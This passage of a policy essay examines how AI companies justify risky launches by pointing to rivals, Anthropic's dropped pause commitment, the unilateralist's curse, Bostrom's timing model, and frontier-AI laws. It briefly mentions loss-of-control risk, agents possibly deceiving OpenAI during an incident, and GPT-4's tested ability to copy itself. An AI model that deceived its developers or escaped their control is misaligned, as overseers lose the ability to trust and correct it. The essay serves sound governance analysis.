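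OpenAI reported that even after this training, the model did not reach the High level in either area. It generally did worse than o3, which OpenAI sold only as a service and rated below High. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model from another developer scored close to the retrained gpt-oss without any harmful training of its own. OpenAI concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological abilities available in open models but would not substantially advance them.

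This is a good use of marginal risk. OpenAI tested the most dangerous version of its own model it could make, and comparing that with rivals' ordinary versions would, if anything, exaggerate the risk gpt-oss added. OpenAI also didn't need its competitor clause, because the model had stayed below the High level. The comparison would have mattered much more if the retrained model had been dangerous and OpenAI had released gpt-oss because rivals' models were dangerous too. Once released, gpt-oss became one of the existing models with which the next developer could compare its own release.

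### How safeguards could fall step by step

If each company measures itself against the others, safeguards across the industry could fall in two ways. Williams and colleagues call the sudden one a race to the bottom, in which one careless developer sets a lower standard and the others drop towards it to stay competitive. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer keeps its safeguards from falling to that developer's level. But in the example above, every company with 99% filters could go down to 65% and still keep that promise. If a newcomer then arrived with filters that stopped only 30%, they could all go down to 35%.

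Total risk can rise gradually even if no developer is careless, because each decision can raise the baseline for the next. If each company accepts a 10% increase over the level after the previous company's decision, total risk almost doubles after seven decisions.

Both versions can happen even when companies judge one another accurately, which is difficult. A developer has to work out how capable a rival's model is, how good the rival's safeguards are, and how lowering its own safeguards would change the total risk. Some safeguards are invisible from outside, such as removing material from the training data. A company that overlooks them will think the rival is more careless than it is.

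When a developer loosens its safeguards to match a careless rival, it adds less to the risk of weapons misuse than to the risk of loss of control, because each system can escape control in its own way. But even with weapons, an attacker could combine two loosely guarded models with different strengths and do more harm than with either alone.

Lowering a safeguard could also create legal problems. A company that once protected against a danger would struggle to claim later that nobody could have foreseen it. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to that of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where the exposure from any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mine's operator could truthfully say that its own precautions would not have saved him, but courts in some countries would hold all five liable.

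### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, included a narrow competitor clause. It let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, if that developer's actions posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic promised that if it used the exception, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

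Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The exception concerning competitors was much less prominent, in a footnote, and many people understood the commitment as an unconditional promise to pause if necessary. Anthropic dropped the commitment on February 24, 2026.

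Anthropic's main reason was that the total risk depends on every developer. It argued that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

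Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence clear enough to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

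Finally, Anthropic doubted it could meet the standards its old policy implied for future models. RAND, whose security levels Anthropic uses, considers the highest level "currently not possible" and thinks a company would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

Anthropic kept the protections it already had. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company changed its starting point for future safeguards. It used to start from strict safeguards, which it could relax if competitors were careless. It now starts from weaker ones and promises to strengthen them if competitors are careful or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

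### Anthropic's three scenarios

Those promises are in Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Two of the three concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automated AI research.

| Scenario | What Anthropic needs to know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed while it keeps a significant lead |
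| Competitors are careful | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed their overall protection, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | There is strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could add it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

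These promises became more important in November, when Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for automated research. But neither promise to delay seems likely to apply soon. One requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, which will be hard to find while the leading American companies are only months apart. The other requires strong evidence that every competitor is careful, so one secretive or careless developer is enough to release Anthropic from it.

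Appendix A does not cover a close race in which some developers are careful and others aren't, which is roughly the situation today. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and its decision in November to delay pre-training is an example. However, the policy did not require that delay.

Anthropic's promise to match a competitor's better safeguard is modest but useful. It measures Anthropic against the developer with the best safeguard, which pushes standards up, whereas most clauses about competitors allow a company to lower its standards.

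### When Anthropic relies on marginal risk

Anthropic may still go ahead with a dangerous model on the grounds that other developers' models already pose similar risks. Its policy then requires extra work. If it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and justifies its decision partly by marginal risk, its Risk Report must cover four more subjects:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
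- how the comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits come from keeping its models or developing better ones
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the report needs approval from Anthropic's Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust as well as the usual two executives. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if those models add little to the total risk.

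This procedure is better than OpenAI's because people other than the chief executive have to agree. Its obvious weakness is that the executives whose decision is in question make the first judgement on whether the safeguards apply. Anthropic has to do the extra analysis only once it has concluded that the industry-wide risk is high, and the two bodies get a vote only if marginal risk plays a "major" role.

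### Whether anyone has used such a clause

No developer is known to have invoked a competitor clause, and OpenAI would have had to announce doing so. When OpenAI gave Astra its first Critical rating in September 2026, it instead said that the model required stronger safeguards. Anthropic's August report rated all four of its main threats as "low", so its conclusions didn't depend on how dangerous other developers were.

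OpenAI could probably have argued that GLM-5.3 triggered its clause. The model is about as good at building exploits as Claude Mythos Preview, anyone can download its weights, and users can cheaply remove its safety training. GLM-5.3 therefore arguably reaches OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks without having comparable safeguards. OpenAI may have seen no advantage in using the clause, or may have doubted that it could meet the conditions. The clause could change when OpenAI finishes rewriting its framework.

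In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses for safety while others continue without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". Small versions have occurred since. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic began its six-week delay in November, while other developers carried on. Neither pause has been long enough to show whether careless developers would set the pace.

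If Meta or Amazon had quietly decided that a model stayed below a threshold because similar help was already available, outsiders might never have found out.

### The dispute over Anthropic's change

For some critics, the main problem was trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic could point to its footnote and to the right it had always reserved to revise the policy. But people wanted the promises for times when keeping them would be hard, and a promise the company can withdraw at those times gives little protection.

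Williams and Freund worry more about the effects of the change, which they think makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with an unacceptable risk because doing so no longer means visibly breaking a promise. A pause would also have been a believable warning because it would have hurt the company so much. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but justifies going ahead won't cause the same alarm. Eleven other companies had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and some might now weaken their promises without adding anything in return.

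Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the rewrite, gives the fullest defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. He says a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals when he helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He wanted them to push companies into building safeguards, to test practices that governments could later require, and to create agreement about the risks.

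Karnofsky thinks the old policy was doing the first of these badly. The promise to resist jailbreaks had worked well because it was ambitious but achievable and gave many teams a shared goal. But the policy also implied a promise to protect future models against state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought they might well need that protection within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve it in time without a pause that could last years. Staff could gamble on unlikely solutions, or make small improvements and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

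The old policy also gave staff who assessed risks an enormous incentive to conclude that a model hadn't crossed one of the higher thresholds, because the company would have to stop if they concluded that it had. Karnofsky doesn't think they made unreasonable decisions, but he says he felt the pressure.

He also doubts that one company stopping alone would have the effect critics expect. While the evidence remains ambiguous, a company that paused might look alarmist, and competitors would see a chance to raise money and hire its staff. He compares the leader of a race to a player offering a draw, whose offer is more convincing when that player is winning. He says a pause might still be right in some future circumstances, but he can't define them well enough to commit to pausing in advance.

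In November, Anthropic said it had met a threshold close to one that, by Karnofsky's account, would have required a pause or slowdown under the old policy. This fits his argument, which implies that a company will more readily admit meeting a threshold when doing so no longer forces it to stop. But to people who valued the old promise, this was the situation it was meant for. Nobody can know whether, if the old policy had still applied, Anthropic would have stopped, used its footnote, or found a reason to say it hadn't met the threshold.

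Karnofsky also wrote in February that he didn't believe a policy like this would slow any frontier company significantly. Six months later, OpenAI's framework required the company to slow its work on Astra. The delay was less than four weeks, which may not count as significant, but it suggests that a written rule can sometimes delay a company's work.

His argument works best against promising a pause of unknown length to meet a standard that nobody can yet reach, and less well against smaller promises. Anthropic's six-week delay and its 14-day wait before using new models in research suggest that it could have replaced the old commitment with a short, fixed delay at each threshold, which would have been a much smaller sacrifice than stopping for years.

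Karnofsky agrees with his critics that the world can't leave the problem to companies. A comment under his essay quotes a reader who was saddened less by the broken commitment than by what he saw as an unwillingness to take responsibility for regulation. Williams and Freund argue, similarly but more mildly, that if Anthropic's real difficulty is that it can't act alone, it should campaign harder for rules that apply to everyone.

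### What GovAI's researchers suggest

Despite these concerns, Williams and Freund became more positive about the new policy as they studied it. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the footnote, which would have tempted the company to call its added risk small even when it wasn't. They preferred Anthropic's choice to drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks and plans. Those plans now include a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that Anthropic doesn't treat as binding.

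They still think Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for anyone else. It could commit a minimum number of staff or amount of money to the roadmap's goals, and require its Board to approve any launch above a certain capability level. It could also promise to work with independent reviewers, which would encourage suitable organisations to form. These measures would be a small burden compared with a pause, and a competitor's carelessness is no good reason to avoid them.

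None of this would stop safeguards from falling step by step across the industry, and the earlier GovAI brief left remedies for that to later work. One partial remedy is to compare against a fixed date, as some companies' thresholds already do. OpenAI measures some dangerous abilities against the tools of 2021, and Anthropic suggests the best models of 2023 as a baseline for new biological weapons. If companies also used a fixed baseline to measure the effect of lowering a safeguard, they couldn't treat each other's latest decisions as the starting point. In the example of repeated 10% increases, the second company would have to report a rise of 21%, and the seventh a rise of 95%.

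## When the most responsible option is still highly dangerous

In the worked comparison of a company and its less careful rival, the total risk of catastrophe was 9.75% if the company launched now and 10.9% if it waited. For simplicity, catastrophe here means the death of all eight billion people. A company that believes these figures would see launching as the safer choice, but launching would still leave the world with nearly a one in ten chance of catastrophe, about half of it from the company's own model. Whether the company may launch therefore depends on more than which option has the lower total risk.

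### Choosing the lowest total risk

The simplest view is that the company should launch, because 9.75% is less than 10.9%. The difference of 1.15 percentage points amounts to 92 million expected deaths. On this view, a company that waits so that any catastrophe will be someone else's fault is putting its conscience ahead of other people's lives. Anthropic makes a similar argument against pausing alone, warning in its policy that the result could be "a world that is less safe", as quoted by PC Gamer.

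But the total risk leaves out who causes it. If the company launches, the chance that its own model kills everyone rises from 1% to 5%, which adds 320 million expected deaths. The chance that the rival's model does so falls by 5 points, which means 400 million fewer expected deaths. Most people don't think a surgeon may kill four healthy patients and use their organs to save five sick ones.

Most people would drop their objection to launching if the launch removed far more risk than it created. If the company's model carried a 1 in 10,000 risk and launching it would remove a 50% risk from the rival, refusing would look like vanity. The objection is much stronger when, as here, the gain is small compared with the harm the company itself might cause.

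Always choosing the option with the lowest total risk sets no upper limit on the risk accepted. One proposed limit is the "Faust parameter", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept for the sake of continued AI development. Aaronson put his own at 2%. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström warns in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

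### Whether Anthropic is racing to be first

Amodei rejects the argument for going first, which critics often attribute to Anthropic. In November, he wrote that his "Race to the Top" means getting other companies to copy Anthropic's precautions, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. To encourage this, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them.

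He also rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He believes careful developers can make the risk very small, and if so, a careful company shouldn't have to choose between a 9.75% and a 10.9% chance of disaster.

Amodei concedes that his strategy works best for the leading company, though he says it still works to some extent from second place. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is running two races at once, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practices, and draws other companies into both. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even the best current practices are far from adequate.

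Others doubt that Anthropic wants to slow down at all. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, the company said in June 2026 that the world should have the option of pausing AI development, but repeated its case against pausing alone. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa didn't think the statement was "a genuine call to slow down", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post on LessWrong, calls it close to lip service.

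Anthropic's six-week delay in November is some evidence against these critics, and so is a change in what Amodei asks of governments. In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wanted limited rules until there was stronger evidence of danger, but by November he was proposing legal speed limits. His denial is believable as a statement of his intentions, but a company that thinks it must stay near the front to have any influence will face many of the same temptations as one that wants to be first.

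### Risk without consent

Häggström asks readers to imagine a taxi ride with two family members. A drawbridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Almost anyone would refuse. Häggström points out that the driver at least asked, while AI companies have asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

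This objection applies whatever the rival does. If the company has no right to risk other people's lives, it still has no right to do so when a competitor is reckless.

Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that people put one another at risk all the time, by driving to work or by talking to someone while they have the flu. He is right that banning every risk imposed without consent would forbid ordinary life, and Häggström accepts that some risks are too small to matter. But the company in the example exposes every stranger on Earth to a 5% chance of death, which is far greater than the risk from driving. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year and the country has over 200 million drivers, so an average driver's chance of killing any particular stranger in a year is around one in a trillion.

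Requiring each person's consent also has a practical problem. A patient can refuse an operation, but if everyone could veto a large engineering project, nobody would ever build one. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent. In 2025 he called for elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. He later suggested in *Full speed ahead!* that at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

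A defender of the launch could answer that nobody consented to the risk of waiting either, and that a sensible person who had to choose would take 9.75% over 10.9%. Doctors reason this way when they operate on an unconscious patient because they can't ask the patient, but a company with months to prepare a launch can ask the people it would put at risk. If it did, many of them would probably reject both options and ask why nobody was stopping the rival.

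### Why a company should distrust its own answer

The company's figures are also likely to be biased towards launching, partly because of money, though Häggström suspects that glory and ambition matter more to Amodei.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that the unilateralist's curse affects even a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. If each member can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for the group, and the most optimistic estimate is usually too high. If each of N members has an independent chance q of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − q)^N.

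Suppose a launch would raise the total risk by 1 percentage point, and that companies' estimates of this change have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. Each company then has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that launching makes the world safer. If self-interest also shifts every estimate by half a point in favour of launching, the chance rises to 31%.

| Companies able to launch | Chance of a mistaken launch, unbiased estimates | With a half-point bias |
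|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 31% |
| 2 | 29% | 52% |
| 5 | 58% | 84% |
| 10 | 82% | 98% |

One remedy is to require a larger apparent benefit before acting. Bostrom and colleagues give an example with a group of four, in which the typical error in estimating the benefit is as large as the typical real effect. They calculate that each member should act only if the benefit seems larger than one typical error. In the worked comparison, launching seemed to lower the risk by 1.15 points. Under this rule, that would be enough only if the company's typical error were less than about 1.15 points, which is hard to believe when its estimates depend on a rival's secret plans.

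A majority vote works better still. If the five companies with unbiased estimates followed it, the chance of a mistaken launch would fall from 58% to 3%, provided their errors were independent. Each company could still believe it was right, and the paper's slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". American microbiologists set a precedent in 1974, when a large group of them stopped their research on combining DNA from different organisms until they had discussed the dangers together. They agreed on safety guidelines at a conference the next year.

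Choosing the voters is difficult. People who think AI is too dangerous to build probably don't start AI companies, so a vote among those companies leaves out many of the people most likely to object. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem in general terms and consider giving a vote to everyone the action would affect.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, another LessWrong post, points out that the unilateralist's curse applies only to people who act on their own judgement without considering everyone else's. A rational member would reason that their choice matters only if nobody else acts, in which case the others probably all saw something wrong with the idea. In one example, where 15 people each have impressions that are 75% accurate, a rational member who thinks the action is good should take it only about 15% of the time.

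This reasoning is harder to apply to AI companies. A rival may be holding back because its model isn't ready, so its delay is weak evidence that it thinks launching is dangerous. A careful company can also fairly object to the paper's assumption that it doesn't matter who launches, but nearly every company believes it is the careful one.

Self-distrust also has drawbacks. If only conscientious companies practise it, the others will launch first. Bostrom and colleagues also admit that many advances came from people who ignored the majority, and that following their principle might have kept Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War. A company should therefore get the estimates from someone else rather than treat its own doubts as proof that it must wait.

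### The victims of delay

All the arguments so far have been about the people a launch might kill. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts those who die while the world waits for superintelligence, about 170,000 a day. He compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

His simplest calculation assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would raise their life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone with probability x, the average is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 97%. If success added only 20 years, from 40 to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

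Those figures compare launching now with never launching. Waiting a few years might be better than either, because safety research lowers the risk in the meantime. Under Bostrom's formula, the company should keep waiting as long as another year of safety work saves more expected life than is lost to ordinary deaths that year. The table gives some of the optimal delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, plus a column for a 10% risk, calculated with the same formula.

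| Yearly fall in risk from safety work | Risk now 5% | Risk now 10% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 10% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 1.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1 year | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

For a 10% risk, the decision to wait depends on whether safety work cuts the risk by more than about 20% a year. If it halves the risk each year, waiting 1.6 years lowers it to 3.4%.

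Some of the results depend heavily on the assumptions. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the advice is to launch at once. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the advice is to wait 29 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the advice is again to launch at once.

Bostrom supports some pauses. He thinks safety research will go fastest just after developers have a working system, because they can then study it. In his more detailed calculations, the best choice is often to pause for a few months or years at that point. His motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He most favours a leading company using up its own lead, since such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. He also lists ways pauses can backfire, for example by moving the work to less scrupulous developers, or by coming so early that people refuse to pause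 again later.

His assumption about deaths probably overstates the harm of waiting. He assumes that people die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year, which gives them an average of 40 remaining years. But the current 170,000 deaths a day amount to about 0.8% of the population a year. The higher rate makes sense over several decades, as today's population ages, but the current rate is a better estimate of how many people would die during a short delay. With 0.8% in the formula, the best delay for a 10% risk that falls by 10% a year is about four years instead of none.

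Counting average years of life also gives some repugnant answers. Bostrom notes that the risk in his formula could stand for the share of humanity that a launch kills. By the same arithmetic, it would be right to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years.

Häggström's main objection is that Bostrom counts only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and Bostrom found in earlier work that very long delays can be worthwhile when those generations count. Bostrom leaves them out deliberately and says that his results don't support any policy by themselves. Häggström considers this an evasion, because policymakers may use the results anyway. He also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Heart patients choose to accept the risk of surgery, but a launch would put everyone at risk, including healthy children and people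 who had refused.

The surgery argument is especially weak in a race. If the rival is going to launch anyway, the company's delay postpones a cure for ageing very little, since the rival's system could find it too. Most launches also offer far less than 1,400 years of life. Even without a rival, Bostrom's formula, with the death rate he uses, implies that the company in the worked comparison should wait about nine months if a year of safety work lowers its risk from 5% to 1%. Some people would die because of a delay, so a company shouldn't wait longer than its safety work requires, but those deaths don't justify skipping the work.

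### A procedure for a risky launch

None of these arguments is enough on its own to decide whether to launch. A lower total risk is a good reason to launch only if the risk estimate is reliable, and even then it doesn't give a company the right to decide for everyone. A procedure can deal with both problems.

The company should first look for an option safer than either launching or waiting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that giving the model only to selected defenders carries a 1.5% risk and lowers the harm from the rival's launch by 40%. The total risk is then 7.4%. The company had compared only launching and waiting, so it wrongly concluded that a full launch was its safest option.

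If a full launch still looks best, people with nothing to gain from it should estimate the inputs. The company would give them its evidence but not choose the figures. They should write down their estimates separately, so that they don't influence one another, and the company should use the median, which one extreme answer can't move far. They should also give ranges, so that the company can test whether its conclusion holds across them. The table runs this test on the worked comparison, using invented ranges and changing one input at a time.

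| Input | Starting value | Estimators' range | Launching is safer if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own risk if it launches now | 5% | 4% to 7% | Below 6.2% |
| Risk from a rival launch | 20% | 10% to 25% | Above 15.5% |
| Chance that the rival launches | 50% | 40% to 70% | Above 39% |
| Displacement | 50% | 20% to 60% | Above 38% |
| Speed-up | 0 | 0 to 15 points | Below 12 points |

Four of the five ranges include values at which waiting is safer, so the company shouldn't launch. The test would permit a launch under other estimates. Suppose the company's own risk is 1% to 2% if it launches now and 0.5% if it does more safety work first. Suppose also that the rival's risk is 30% to 50%, its chance of launching is 60% to 80%, displacement is 50% to 80%, and the speed-up is at most 10 percentage points. Launching is then safer across all these ranges. Even with the values least favourable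 to launching, the total risk is 12.3% if the company launches and 18.4% if it waits.

A company that passes this test should publish the absolute risk. In the second example, it would have to announce that its launch would leave the world with a 5% to 24% chance of catastrophe, with its own model contributing up to 2 percentage points. This announcement would rightly cause alarm. If the company said only that its model made the world safer, that would also be true, but few people would realise they were in danger.

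People without a commercial stake should then approve or refuse the launch. A vote of the world's population isn't practical within a few months, so an elected government is probably the nearest substitute, although governments can have their own reasons to race. OpenAI would have little reason to object in principle, since it argued in June that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules for AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

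Before launching, the company should also write down what would make it stop. Häggström recalls that OpenAI, in its technical report on GPT-4, judged the model "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources, and called for further research. It released the model anyway. A condition set in advance would have made clear which results were good enough for release.

Test results can't be the only conditions for withdrawing the model. In one calculation, Bostrom assumes that a system's chance of failing a safety test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 10% risk would then pass five tests in a row 59% of the time, and one with a 20% risk 33% of the time, so five passes do little to distinguish them. The company should therefore also agree to withdraw the model if the rival cancels its launch, since the rival was the reason for going first.

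A company that justifies a risky launch by pointing to a rival should offer to pause if the rival does. It should make the offer early, because if the rival accepts, the risky launch is no longer needed. A company that would launch even then has some other motive. The offer should state how long the pause would last and how each side could check that the other has paused.

Executives have come close to such an offer. After the attack on Hugging Face, Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. But it is much easier to agree that a pause should be possible than to agree to pause,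 and the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) argues that the hard part is getting rivals to commit.

The unilateralist's curse can also block a joint pause. If five companies must all agree and each has an independent 16% chance of wrongly refusing, the pause fails 58% of the time.

### What companies already promise

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised parts of this procedure, but neither has promised all of it.

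| Step | Nearest existing promise | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Try the intermediate options | OpenAI's safety advisers can recommend a more limited launch | OpenAI doesn't have to compare the total risk of each option |
| Get disinterested estimates | Anthropic hosts METR's evaluators and bars its outside reviewers from having a financial interest | They study Anthropic's models, not what rivals will do |
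| Test the ranges | None | Estimators could make their ranges too narrow |
| Publish the absolute risk | Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks | It can use words such as "low" instead of numbers |
| Get outside approval | Anthropic's Board and Trust must approve if marginal risk plays a major role | Its executives first decide whether it does |
| Set stopping conditions | OpenAI has deadlines for pausing suspicious training runs | They don't cover a model already on sale |
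| Offer to pause | Anthropic promises to delay until it matches its competitors' protection if they are all careful | One careless competitor is enough to cancel the promise |

Testing the ranges would be the easiest step to add, since a company that has estimates can do it in an afternoon. It would also be one of the most useful, because it would show whether the decision to launch depends on a single favorable guess.

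### How the procedure could fail

The estimators could all be wrong in the same way. If they rely on the same leaked report about a rival, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, and the median estimate will be as wrong as the report. An estimator who starts from different evidence may be more useful than several who share the same sources.

Publishing the estimates could also make the race worse. If a company announced that a rival was 70% likely to launch a dangerous model, the announcement might alarm the rival's investors or lead a third company to hurry. The first company could keep some details about the rival private, but not the total risk.

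Accepting the outside body's refusal would also raise the risk to the world from 9.75% to 10.9%, if the figures are right. But a company can rarely know such figures to within a percentage point, and if it can overrule a refusal whenever it calculates that launching would lower the risk, the approval requirement doesn't constrain it. Accepting the refusal will still seem absurd to someone who cares only about the total risk. If the gap were much larger, the company would have reason to show the approvers the evidence again quickly.

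The most serious weakness is that the procedure takes time and binds only those who adopt it. Disinterested estimates, public comment and approval might take two or three months, about as long as one leading company's lead over another. A company could shorten the process by collecting most of the estimates during training, before it knows exactly how capable the model will be, but a rival that skips every step could still launch while the approvers are reading the evidence.

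## Laws and agreements that bind competitors too

A careless rival can overtake a company that follows a careful procedure, unless the law makes the rival follow it too. In the worked comparison, launching first was slightly safer than waiting, partly because the rival had a 50% chance of launching. If a law cut that chance to 20%, the total risk would fall from 9.75% to 6.9% if the company launched now and from 10.9% to 5% if it waited, so waiting would become the safer choice. On these figures, waiting would be safer even if the law prevented only a quarter of the rival's launches.

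A law could instead let the rival launch only after it does more safety work. If that work made the rival's launch five times less dangerous, as it does for the company's own, the total risk after waiting would be 3%.

### What the law requires at launch

Existing laws do much less than this. California's SB 53, the first American law on the safety of frontier AI, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The state's governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

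The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A voluntary Code of Practice gives them one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train | The same developers, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Developers that offer models with "systemic risk" in the EU, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
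| What they must provide at launch | A public summary of their risk assessments and of outsiders' part in them | The same | Under the Code, a report to the EU's AI Office on risks and safeguards |
| Whether a regulator can block a launch | No | Only over a missing filing about owners and contacts, or an unpaid fee | Launches need no approval, but the European Commission can demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model |
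| How competitors' models count | They don't make a danger exempt | The same | They can shorten the assessment, but only if their own risks are acceptable |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Dates | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

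SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish a safety framework and comply with it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company that breaks its own published rules therefore breaks the law. But it can weaken those rules at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company with strict, precise rules also has more ways to break the law than one with vague rules, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

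SB 53 is stricter about comparisons with competitors. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes dangerous information that people can already find in similar form outside AI models of this kind, such as in a textbook. A developer can't exclude information just because a rival's chatbot already provides it, which makes it harder for each launch to become part of the baseline for the next. However, the law sets no limit on acceptable risk, so a company can still consider its rivals when it decides whether to launch.

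California's maximum fine is only 0.03% of the gain from the hypothetical launch that would earn a company's owners $3 billion. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, which might change its decision to launch.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The incident rules also have a gap, because both states count loss of control of a model only if it kills or injures someone. The July attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, so it might count only if OpenAI's agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York could tighten the details later, because its Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency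 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Companies that signed the Code's safety chapter promise to go ahead only if they themselves judge the risks acceptable under criteria they set in advance, and they must show the AI Office their reasoning. The Commission will usually be able to act only after a launch, which is too late if the developer has published the weights.

The US has no comparable federal law. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 created a voluntary review of frontier models before release, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* explains. Ten days later, the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, and Anthropic had to switch the model off. The government can therefore stop a model in practice, but it has no settled procedure for deciding when to do so.

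### The letter and the Accord

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, counts 1,134 signatories, while Fortune reported more than 1,200. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Because they asked only for the means to slow down, someone who opposed a slowdown at the time could have signed the letter.

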